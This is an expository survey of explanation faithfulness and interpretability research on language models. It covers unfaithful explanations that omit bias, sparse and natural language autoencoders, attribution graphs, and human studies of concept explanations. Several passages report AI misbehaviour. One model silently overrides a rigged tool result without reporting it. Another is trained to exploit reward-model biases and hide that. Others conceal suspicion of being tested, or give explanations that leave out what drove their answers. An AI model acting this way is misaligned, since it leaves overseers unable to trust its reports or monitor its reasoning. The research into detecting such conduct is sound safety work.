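In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example in which GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the other applicant, who was now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

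The method uses a second language model, GPT-4o, to list the concepts in a question and to remove or replace each one. The model being tested answers every version 50 times. A concept's measured effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities before and after the edit. Its stated effect is the share of the model's explanations that imply the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across the concepts in a question. Most questions have few concepts, so a statistical model pools information across questions to make the estimates more stable.

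| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Medical exam | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Each figure comes from only 30 questions, and the uncertainty is large. On social bias, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, so the ranking of the models could be wrong. Newer models have since replaced all three.

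In one question, GPT-4o was told about a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was "generally incompetent". It almost always answered that this could not be determined, and its explanations cited what the men were doing. Yet the men's tasks had a measured effect of 0.03 on its answers, while their wealth had an effect of 0.64. The explanations never mentioned wealth. When wealth was removed from the question, the model often chose the man who had asked for help. It seems that mentioning wealth made the model cautious, probably because of safety training, and that its explanations attributed this caution only to the question's ambiguity.

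In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest measured effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor who read only the explanations would have misjudged which evidence mattered most. However, the model may have used a concept even if its measured effect is small. If two symptoms point to the same diagnosis, removing either one may not change the answer because the other remains. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest editing several at once.

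Correlation also does not reflect what kind of concept an explanation omits. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the social bias questions, but its explanations more often left out the influence of a bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the effect of safety measures. Someone choosing a model to screen job applicants might reasonably prefer GPT-4o despite its lower score.

### Searching for influences that the reasoning omits

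*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such omissions in decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests concepts that might matter. For each concept, it writes one version of an application that emphasises the concept and another that removes it. A statistical test, corrected for the number of concepts tested, then checks whether decisions change more often in one direction than the other. A concept counts as an unstated influence if it passes this test and the deciding model's written reasoning cites it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

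They tested seven models and found many small effects. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the flipped cases. In hiring, the unstated effects of gender and race all favoured women and Black applicants, by about 3 to 5 points. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points and usually did not cite the language. The other six models cited it too often for it to count as unstated.

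Some flips could be due to chance, and a faithful explanation of those would not mention religion. Suppose that adding the religious affiliation turned 6 per cent of the loan decisions into approvals and 2.3 per cent into rejections. If chance accounted for 2.3 per cent in each direction, religion would explain the remaining 3.7 points. That is a little under half the flips, still far more than the 12.4 per cent citation rate. The explanations therefore probably do omit religion's influence in this case, though the citation rate alone exaggerates the omission. Other findings are less certain, since a third of the reported effects had 95 per cent confidence intervals that included zero.

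*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar idea to single words. For example, it inserts "secretly" into a sentence about someone who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The explanation counts as faithful if it mentions the word when the decision changes and omits it when the decision stays the same. The paper uses this indirect measure because the model's internal computation is unavailable.

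*Self-Interpretability* (2025) offers more positive evidence. Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to the attributes of options when choosing between them, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with those that guided the choices, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, and training on accurate reports improved the match. The models could not have inferred the weights from general knowledge, because the researchers had only just instilled them.

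These correlations are moderate; 0.54 accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation. The task was also easier in one respect, because the researchers named the attributes and asked for their weights, whereas Matton and colleagues and Arcuschin and colleagues did not tell the model what to mention. A model may be able to report an influence when asked about it directly, yet omit it from an ordinary explanation.

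### When a language model writes the edits

Most of these tests depend on edits by language models. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) evaluate explanations based on such edits against texts whose causal structure is known. They first write equations that set each concept's value from other concepts and random noise. In their data on job applicants, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality. GPT-4o then turns the concept values into a personal statement, following a template and a description of the statement's author.

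To create the reference version, the researchers change one concept, keep the noise, template and author the same, and recompute every concept that depends on the one they changed. Changing an applicant's gender may therefore also change the education and experience in the statement. GPT-4o then writes the text again with random sampling switched off. The total effect of gender is the difference between the explained model's outputs for the original and reference texts.

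The team compared eight explanation methods on five models and three tasks: screening applicants, diagnosing diseases and predicting violence against nurses. They measured the error in each method's estimated effects and how often the method correctly identified which of two concept changes had the larger effect on a class's probability. Random ordering would score roughly 0.5 on the second measure.

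| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Similar texts, found with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Similar texts, found by their predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The first two methods look up existing texts with the desired concept value, much like the simple baseline in *CEBaB*. Edits by a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, ordered the effects no better than chance. In earlier research on the restaurant reviews, however, such edits beat looking up similar texts. Toker and colleagues argue that people wrote the reference edits for the reviews by changing a few words, and that language models edit in the same way. Doing well on the reviews may mainly show that a model can imitate a human editor.

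This explanation is plausible, but the result does not mean that edits by language models are useless. Changing only an applicant's gender measures its direct effect, whereas the benchmark's reference also includes its effects through education and experience. The team tried to reduce this mismatch by allowing Gemini to change concepts that depend on gender, but Gemini had to guess how because it had not been given the equations. In a smaller comparison, an instruction to hold all other concepts fixed gave a slightly lower error (0.54) than the instruction used in the main experiments (0.57).

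The direct effect is also closer to what Matton and colleagues want to measure, which is how the model responds when one concept changes and the rest of the question stays the same. The poor result in *LIBERTy* therefore does not invalidate their findings, but it does mean that an effect measured with such edits should not be treated as the total effect of being a different applicant.

The reference texts in *LIBERTy* also have limits. People who checked them found the intended concept values in 94 per cent of cases overall but only 85 per cent for the job applicants. GPT-4o may change incidental wording when it writes a text again, and the explained model may respond to those changes. The best method's error was 0.16 when it explained DeBERTa but 0.48 when it explained GPT-4o. The method finds similar texts using a DeBERTa model trained on the same task, which probably gives it an advantage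 when explaining DeBERTa.

Even an edit that changes the right concept can introduce other changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for reward models, which score language models' responses during training, by rewriting each text twice. Suppose a reward model gives a gloomy response a score of 5. A language model rewrites it to be cheerful and also corrects its spelling, and the score rises to 8, so the apparent effect of cheerfulness is 3. The language model then makes the corrected response gloomy again, and it scores 6. Both rewritten versions have correct spelling, so the difference of 2 between them is the estimated effect of cheerfulness, and the remaining point came from the spelling. The correction works only if the side effects are the same in both directions. If the language model also lengthens responses when it makes them cheerful and shortens them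 when it makes them gloomy, the estimate will still include the effect of length.

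## Concept dictionaries and text readouts for large language models

Editing a text can show that a concept affects a language model's answer, but only if someone has thought of the concept, and it doesn't show how the model computes that answer. Researchers have therefore looked for concepts in the model's activations. They can study individual neurons, each of which produces one of the numbers in an activation, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

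The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three concepts that rarely occur together. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. The first neuron's value then changes with all three concepts, so anyone who studied that neuron alone would see a mixture, even though each direction represents one concept.

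### Rewriting an activation as a few directions

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It rewrites an activation h as

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b + e,

where each d is a direction from a learned dictionary, each z is that direction's strength (zero or positive), b is a constant and e is the error. Most of the strengths are zero for any one activation. If ĥ is the activation rebuilt without e, the standard training loss is

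loss = average of |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of many or strong directions. For the three directions above, with h = (3, 0.1), λ = 0.2 and b = 0, strengths of about 3.06 and 0.11 on the first two directions reconstruct h exactly, with a loss of 0.63. A strength of 3 on the first direction alone leaves an error of (0, 0.1) but gives a lower loss of 0.01 + 0.6 = 0.61. Training therefore favours leaving out the small second component of h, even if the rest of the network relies on it.

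In practice, the dictionaries are very large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used 73,728 directions for a layer of 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Between 80 and 320 of those directions were active at a time. That is too many directions to label by hand, so a program collects the passages in which each direction is most active, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common.

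A common test of such a label is fuzzing. The tester marks words in several passages, and a language model given only the label and the marked passages must pick the passages where the marked words are the ones on which the direction was active. This tests how well the label names the direction, since a good label predicts when the direction is active, but it doesn't test whether the model being explained uses the direction.

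*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. A direction labelled "ends with 91" was active while the model was processing the problem, before it called the tool, and one labelled "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. This suggests that the model had already computed the answer and used its own result instead of the tool's.

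To test such an explanation, an analyst can change the strength of one direction from z to z′ and let the model continue from

h′ = h + (z′ − z)d.

The formula leaves the error in place, so any change in the output comes from the chosen direction. Suppose the scores are 6 for "491" and 5 for "492". If setting "ends with 91" to zero lowers the score for "491" to 2 and leaves the score for "492" unchanged, the model switches to "492", so the direction affected the output as the explanation implies.

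### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A single dictionary describes one layer. To trace a decision through many layers, researchers at Anthropic introduced replacement models and attribution graphs in 2025. In a replacement model, dictionary directions, usually called features, replace the model's neurons. An attribution graph shows how the features combined to produce one output. Its arrows run from the words of the prompt through the active features to the answer, and each arrow has an estimate of how much one item contributed to the next. The method calculates these contributions from gradients while holding the model's attention fixed, so the graph can show that the model drew on its earlier answer more than on the tool's answer, but not why it attended to one more than the other.

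The replacement never matches the original exactly, so the graph includes error terms for the difference. Like the "everything else" concept in image classifiers, these error terms make the total correct for that prompt, but they have no label, and the graph cannot show what causes them.

The graph's predictions are also limited because it treats errors and attention as fixed, though both may change in the real model when a feature changes. Researchers therefore alter the feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. If they do, this supports the arrows tested, but the graph may still omit important causes.

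A common measure can overstate how much of a model's behaviour survives when features replace its activations. It compares the rise in prediction error after inserting the activation rebuilt from features with the rise after inserting zeros. If the model's error is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the rebuilt activation and 10.0 with zeros, the dictionary seems to preserve 95 per cent of performance. But a much weaker model might also have an error of 2.4. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a language model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Inserting several could reduce it further.

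Leo Gao and Neel Nanda, who both develop autoencoders, replied. Gao largely agreed and called the comparison with zeros misleading, but wanted to judge autoencoders by both their reconstruction and how well people can explain their features. Nanda thought the conversion to computing power was hard to do reliably, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. Both replies are reasonable, since an autoencoder with a large error can still find a real concept. However, it cannot support a claim that the listed concepts account for the output. Attribution graphs have a similar limit. The July 2025 edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new research, reports that they replicate across several models but can explain only a minority of prompts.

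### Readable labels from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They used a language model to label 100 features from each dictionary and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones.

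Their control helps explain why. When they gave every occurrence of every word in a trained model a new random vector, so that repeated words no longer shared one, the scores fell to near chance. As with the probe on an untrained BERT, a random network still represents different words differently, so a feature can respond to "Thursday" and receive an accurate label. The naming condition then holds, but the label describes the text more than anything the network has learned to do with it.

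One measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one word or a few. Bricken and colleagues, who pioneered these dictionaries for language models in 2023, had earlier found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smallest models too. Autoencoders have also extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The results from random networks are therefore strong evidence against relying on an average label score, but much weaker evidence against any particular feature.

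### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They first ran a simulation in which they knew the true directions. Each simulated activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible directions. When some directions were far more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions and the best found 43 per cent. Nearly all the directions they found were the most common ones, so an auditor using such a dictionary to look for a rare concept would probably miss it.

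When every direction was equally common, the best of the four autoencoder types, which fixes how many directions may be active, recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance, so an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong concepts.

The team then compared ordinary autoencoders with versions with random parts, all trained on activations from real language models. One version fixed the directions at random values, another kept them close to random starting points, and a third randomised the part that determines which passages activate each feature.

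| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most in practice. If a dictionary with random parts allows edits as precise as a trained one does, a successful edit is weak evidence that the network uses the edited concept.

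These versions were less random than they sound, however. In one, directions had to stay "close" to their starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with some entirely different, learned direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the directions in that version could still change substantially through training. In each of the other versions, half of the autoencoder was free to adapt. The comparison shows that the usual scores are not enough to establish that trained dictionaries have found the concepts the model uses, but it doesn't show that the dictionaries are meaningless.

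### Practical tasks

If features captured what a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite several disappointing results, including a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others that found poor generalisation across tasks. In a more recent test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Earlier researchers had trained this model on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models. The model had then learned to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

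The agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Access to a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, with or without the model's training data. The dictionary contained features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. In earlier research, agents succeeded with an autoencoder whose training text included the invented documents. A dictionary's ability to reveal such an idea therefore depends partly on the text used to build it, and an auditor who doesn't know what the model is hiding cannot choose that text in advance.

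A more radical response is to abandon the dictionary and interpret individual neurons again. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the classic examples of superposition. In his view, most neurons that seem to mix meanings began with one meaning and extended it. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He estimates that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

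An automated project that Cammarata started in 2023 had judged about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models have changed since then, but such a large gap between the two figures must also reflect better tools and different standards for what counts as one job. He warns against treating the new figure as precise and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, Goodfire, also finds that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they activate. If this holds elsewhere, analysts could avoid the autoencoder's reconstruction error by studying the model's neurons directly. They would still have to test whether each label is right and whether the output depends on the neuron as claimed.

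### Translating activations into sentences

A label such as "ends with 91" can express only what one feature represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead train a natural language autoencoder to describe a whole activation in ordinary prose. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a text of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

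loss = average of |h − rebuilt activation|².

The two models first train on summaries written by another language model, which brings the share of variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Without the first stage, some early versions produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved, because the loss does not require the text to be readable or true.

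The reconstructor resembles the surrogates used to test other explanations, except that it recovers an activation instead of an output. Because it is a large neural network, it might decode information that no human reader could find in the text. To check for this, the team paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the text carries most of the information.

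Even so, the texts contain many false statements, and the rate of false statements did not fall during training. For example, the verbaliser described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a specific chronicle that did not appear in it. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than statements about details, and true statements were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring words. Deleting a true statement also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to verify individual statements.

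An analyst can check these claims by reading the prompt, but the most important claims are about what the model has not written down, so there is no text to compare them with. The team used interventions to test these. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, a readout indicated that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The team edited the readout to describe a mouse, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked cleanly only about half the time.

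That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, the instructions implied a reward for even numbers, and the model gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the readout made odd answers more common, and neither word names a number. This is better evidence that the edited text affected how the model represented its situation. But a reconstructor that is good at turning text into activations might change the model's output even when the original readout was false. The experiment shows that the description can influence the model, but not that it was accurate before the edit. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

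### Unspoken suspicions and invented ones

Companies particularly want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave differently if it does. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but a readout included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

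Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readouts changed when the suspicion should. They took readouts at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript as suspicious if any readout referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts were suspicious by this measure, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. The 5 per cent threshold is low, since the rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4 per cent. Changes in the rate are more convincing evidence that the readouts track suspicion. Pushing the model's activations towards "being tested" raised the rate in all six evaluations where this was tried, and pushing them the other way lowered it. More realistic prompts gave equal or lower rates in all eleven evaluations tested, though several of the differences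 were within the noise.

The results support comparisons between conditions better than conclusions about a single transcript. In the blackmail test, suspicion appeared less often in the readouts than in the model's own writing, apparently because the 50 positions usually missed the relevant sentences.

A text readout may also contain information that comes from the verbaliser rather than the monitored model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) separates what the monitored model processed from what the verbaliser adds, and interprets some earlier results as cases in which explanations drew on the verbaliser's own processing. In the hidden-objective audit, agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without any training data, which agents with a sparse autoencoder could not reliably do. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the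 audited model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented Oxford study. The source of the information may not matter to an auditor who wants to find out what the model has learned, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a particular activation contained it.

Readouts can be made easier to check by producing them in two steps. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first recover the source text from an activation, then give that text to a separate, unchanged model that answers questions about it. An analyst can read the recovered text to see what each answer is based on. The method improves on training a verbaliser to answer questions directly, but an accurate copy of the source text is mostly evidence about what the model read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that readouts can beat a monitor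 that reads the transcript, but only when an activation contains information missing from the input, such as a secret learned in training.

Simpler readouts leave less room for fabricated content. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that applies one linear map to a layer's activation and returns a list of words. Their version fits separate maps to groups of similar activations, then combines them with weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. In their preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses. Unlike full sentences, however, a list of words cannot express how those steps relate to one another.

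### Readouts as monitors

Some laboratories have changed what they attempt because complete explanations are difficult to produce. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult but translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for this translation.

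Lindsey considers the work urgent because a monitor has to learn more from a model's activations when the model writes down less of its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, Anthropic's team does not consider the text tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

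Running a natural language autoencoder on a long transcript also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to read every position in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Anyone monitoring a model this way therefore has to choose which positions to read, and in the blackmail test, a random choice usually missed the place where the model had openly written its suspicion.

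## What people can infer from concept explanations

Someone who understands a model better should be better at predicting its output on new inputs, which researchers call simulating the model. They should also notice when it relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark, and follow its advice when it is right but ignore it when it is wrong. People can like an explanation, or trust the model more because of it, without understanding the model any better.

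Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people can tell from an explanation what influenced an image classifier's prediction. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation, calculates how much each unit of a network contributed to an output and which part of the picture the contribution came from. It then shows other pictures in which the same unit contributed most, so that people can work out what the unit represents. The team trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around photographs. Online workers, 25 for each type of explanation, saw explanations for bordered photographs and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction.

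With Concept Relevance Propagation, the workers recognised the border's influence 89 per cent of the time and correctly ruled it out 73 per cent of the time. With the best of four heat-map methods, the figures were 75 and 53 per cent. With the worst, Integrated Gradients, they were 54 and 50 per cent, about the same as guessing. Yet the workers who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident in their answers and rated its maps among the clearest. The concept explanations received the lowest ratings for clarity.

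This is good evidence that concepts can help people recognise what a model relies on. But the workers knew which feature to look for, and a black border is easy to spot in example pictures. Even so, they wrongly blamed the border in 27 per cent of the cases where it had no influence.

### Finding a flaw without being told what it is

Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, describes a harder test. The organisers of a competition had planted triggers in an image classifier. One trigger often made the network label a picture "cicada" if it contained a fork. Nicolson created concept vectors from text descriptions and, for each affected class, listed the five concepts whose influence had risen most compared with an unaltered network. A hundred online workers saw these lists and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

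On average, 29 per cent chose correctly, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Results for the twelve triggers ranged from 8 to 74 per cent. Some lists contained nothing related to the trigger, so the low scores do not show that people misread good explanations. Nicolson also identified all four of the competition's secret triggers by testing further concepts whenever something looked odd. This suggests that explanations are more useful when people can ask follow-up questions, although the four triggers were all everyday objects, which the method detected more easily than other kinds, and an engineer knows more about networks than an online worker does.

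When an explanation consists of example pictures, readers also have to decide what the pictures have in common. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested whether people draw the right conclusion from pictures that only partly match. Thirty-three participants evaluated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. For each photograph, they saw five snippets from other images, supposedly showing what the AI had recognised, and rated its performance from 0 to 100. The table describes the snippets for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks and gives the average ratings across all scenes.

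| What the snippets showed | Rating |
|---|---|
| People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 |
| People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

The second set suggests that the AI recognises when someone is on the tracks, whatever they are doing, which is useful for detecting danger. The third suggests that it mistakes walking for standing. Participants rated these two sets about equally. They were much more sensitive to errors about where people were, so they did pay attention to the snippets.

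The ratings are an imperfect measure of what participants inferred, because they also reflected whether people agreed with the AI's verdict. Participants gave the AI 44.3 points when they agreed that a scene was dangerous but the snippets matched only in clothing, and 40.7 points when they disagreed but the snippets matched precisely. This was not a mistake, because Müller had told them they could take the verdict into account. The ratings also cannot distinguish people who did not notice a generalisation from those who disliked it. Participants often complained that the snippets were too varied, which suggests that at least some noticed the variation and considered it a fault.

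In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) examined a more dangerous misreading. If five example pictures all share the background of the classified photograph, the AI may be relying on the background. An instruction video warned the 59 participants that examples could be too similar and that an AI with such examples might fail on other images. They still gave the AI an average of 55.0 points when the background was the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones. When the examples showed a person at the wrong distance from the tracks, participants rated the AI higher if the background stayed the same.

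Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have asked whether the pictures showed what matters for danger, which is an easier question than what the AI had used. They would then have ignored the background because it doesn't matter for danger. This is plausible, though the experiment did not test it directly. Experts might do better than these novices, but a real AI's mistakes would be harder to see. For instance, its examples might all come from sunny days but each show a different place.

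### How many concepts people can use

With a list of named concepts, people don't have to interpret pictures, but they still have to apply the list. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online workers to predict which of four scene categories a network had chosen for a photograph. Some workers received a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present. The interface then added up the corresponding weights for each category. Other workers received only ten example images for each category.

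| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Workers with concept lists scored only three to five percentage points higher than those with examples, and took longer. Results varied widely between workers, so this is weak evidence that the lists helped at all. In the concept groups, each worker's prediction was the category with the highest total from the concepts they had marked. The team had selected photographs for which the true concepts gave the network's answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100 per cent. The errors therefore came from mistakes in recognising concepts, not from arithmetic or anything missing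 from the list.

When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked the workers to weigh simplicity against how often an explanation matched the model's answer, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent chose 64. They recommend fewer than 32. This is a reasonable limit on how much people are willing to read, but there is weaker evidence that it is also the limit on what helps them predict the model, because accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and the choice of photographs removed the main advantage of a longer list.

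Suppose that a list of 8 concepts gives the model's answer for 70 per cent of photographs and a list of 32 gives it for 85 per cent. If people apply the lists as accurately as in the experiment, they would correctly predict about 0.70 × 0.648 = 45 per cent of outputs with the short list and 0.85 × 0.636 = 54 per cent with the long one, ignoring cases where two errors cancel out. The longer list would be better for prediction despite being harder to read, but each photograph would take nearly three times as long. If the extra concepts did not bring the list closer to the model's output, as happened with several of the discovery methods tested earlier, readers would spend the extra time without predicting any better.

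A short list is therefore reasonable for someone who needs a quick indication of what mattered, provided it is not presented as complete. An auditor may need a longer list, perhaps with software to recognize the concepts and do the arithmetic. The auditor could then make more accurate predictions, but would be relying on a calculation instead of following it.

### Language models as readers

Comparing many explanation methods with human participants is expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models instead. The language model first receives a description of a classification task and a list of the concepts that matter for each class. In some versions, it then receives example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that influenced each prediction. It then has to predict the classifier's output on new texts without any explanation,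 because an explanation such as "surgery, high importance" could give away the answer. Its score is the share of outputs it predicts correctly.

The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of settings, used GPT-4o-mini as the reader, and cost about seven dollars. The classifiers identified people's occupations from biographies, positive or negative sentiment in film reviews, and emotions in tweets. The table shows how often each kind of explanation led to better predictions than no explanation, counting ties as half a win.

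| Source of the concepts | Wins against no explanation |
|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 65% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 57% |
| Independent component analysis | 57% |
| The classifier's individual units | 53% |
| Principal component analysis | 47% |
| Singular value decomposition | 44% |

Readers did slightly worse with the last two methods than with no explanation at all. Across methods, readers tended to do better when the concepts preserved more of the classifier's computation, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.46 on four measures of faithfulness. They also tended to do better when a smaller share of the concepts was active at once (a correlation of −0.62). Faithfulness and ease of use both seem to help, and a method can do well on one but poorly on the other.

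However, a reader can predict a classifier's output without understanding the classifier. If a biography mentions heart operations, a reader can guess that a good classifier will answer "surgeon". GPT-4o-mini seems to have guessed this way, since explanations made no detectable difference when the classes had their real names. Explanations clearly helped only when Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". People can guess the same way, so an experiment on how well they predict a model's output needs a group without explanations, and ideally many inputs on which the model gives an unexpected answer.

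Two other language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, ranked the methods in much the same order on a smaller set of tests, so the ranking does not depend on a single language model. This is weaker evidence about people, because language models may share ways of reading that humans do not. A language model doesn't tire after marking 32 concepts, and it may connect a loose set of words to a class more readily than a person would.

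Poché and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' results correlated with those of human participants, but acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank these methods in the same order. They present the simulated readers as an approximation that could motivate human studies, which seems the right use for them. If a language model cannot extract anything useful from a method's explanations, the method may not be worth an expensive experiment with people. But a high score does not show that people would understand the explanations.

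### Following the right advice

Even people who cannot predict a model may be able to tell when to doubt it. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 participants in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Each participant classified ten items, two of which the AI got wrong. Some participants worked alone, some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw whether the AI had detected each of six concepts. One group that saw the concepts could also change them to see how the answer changed.

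| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

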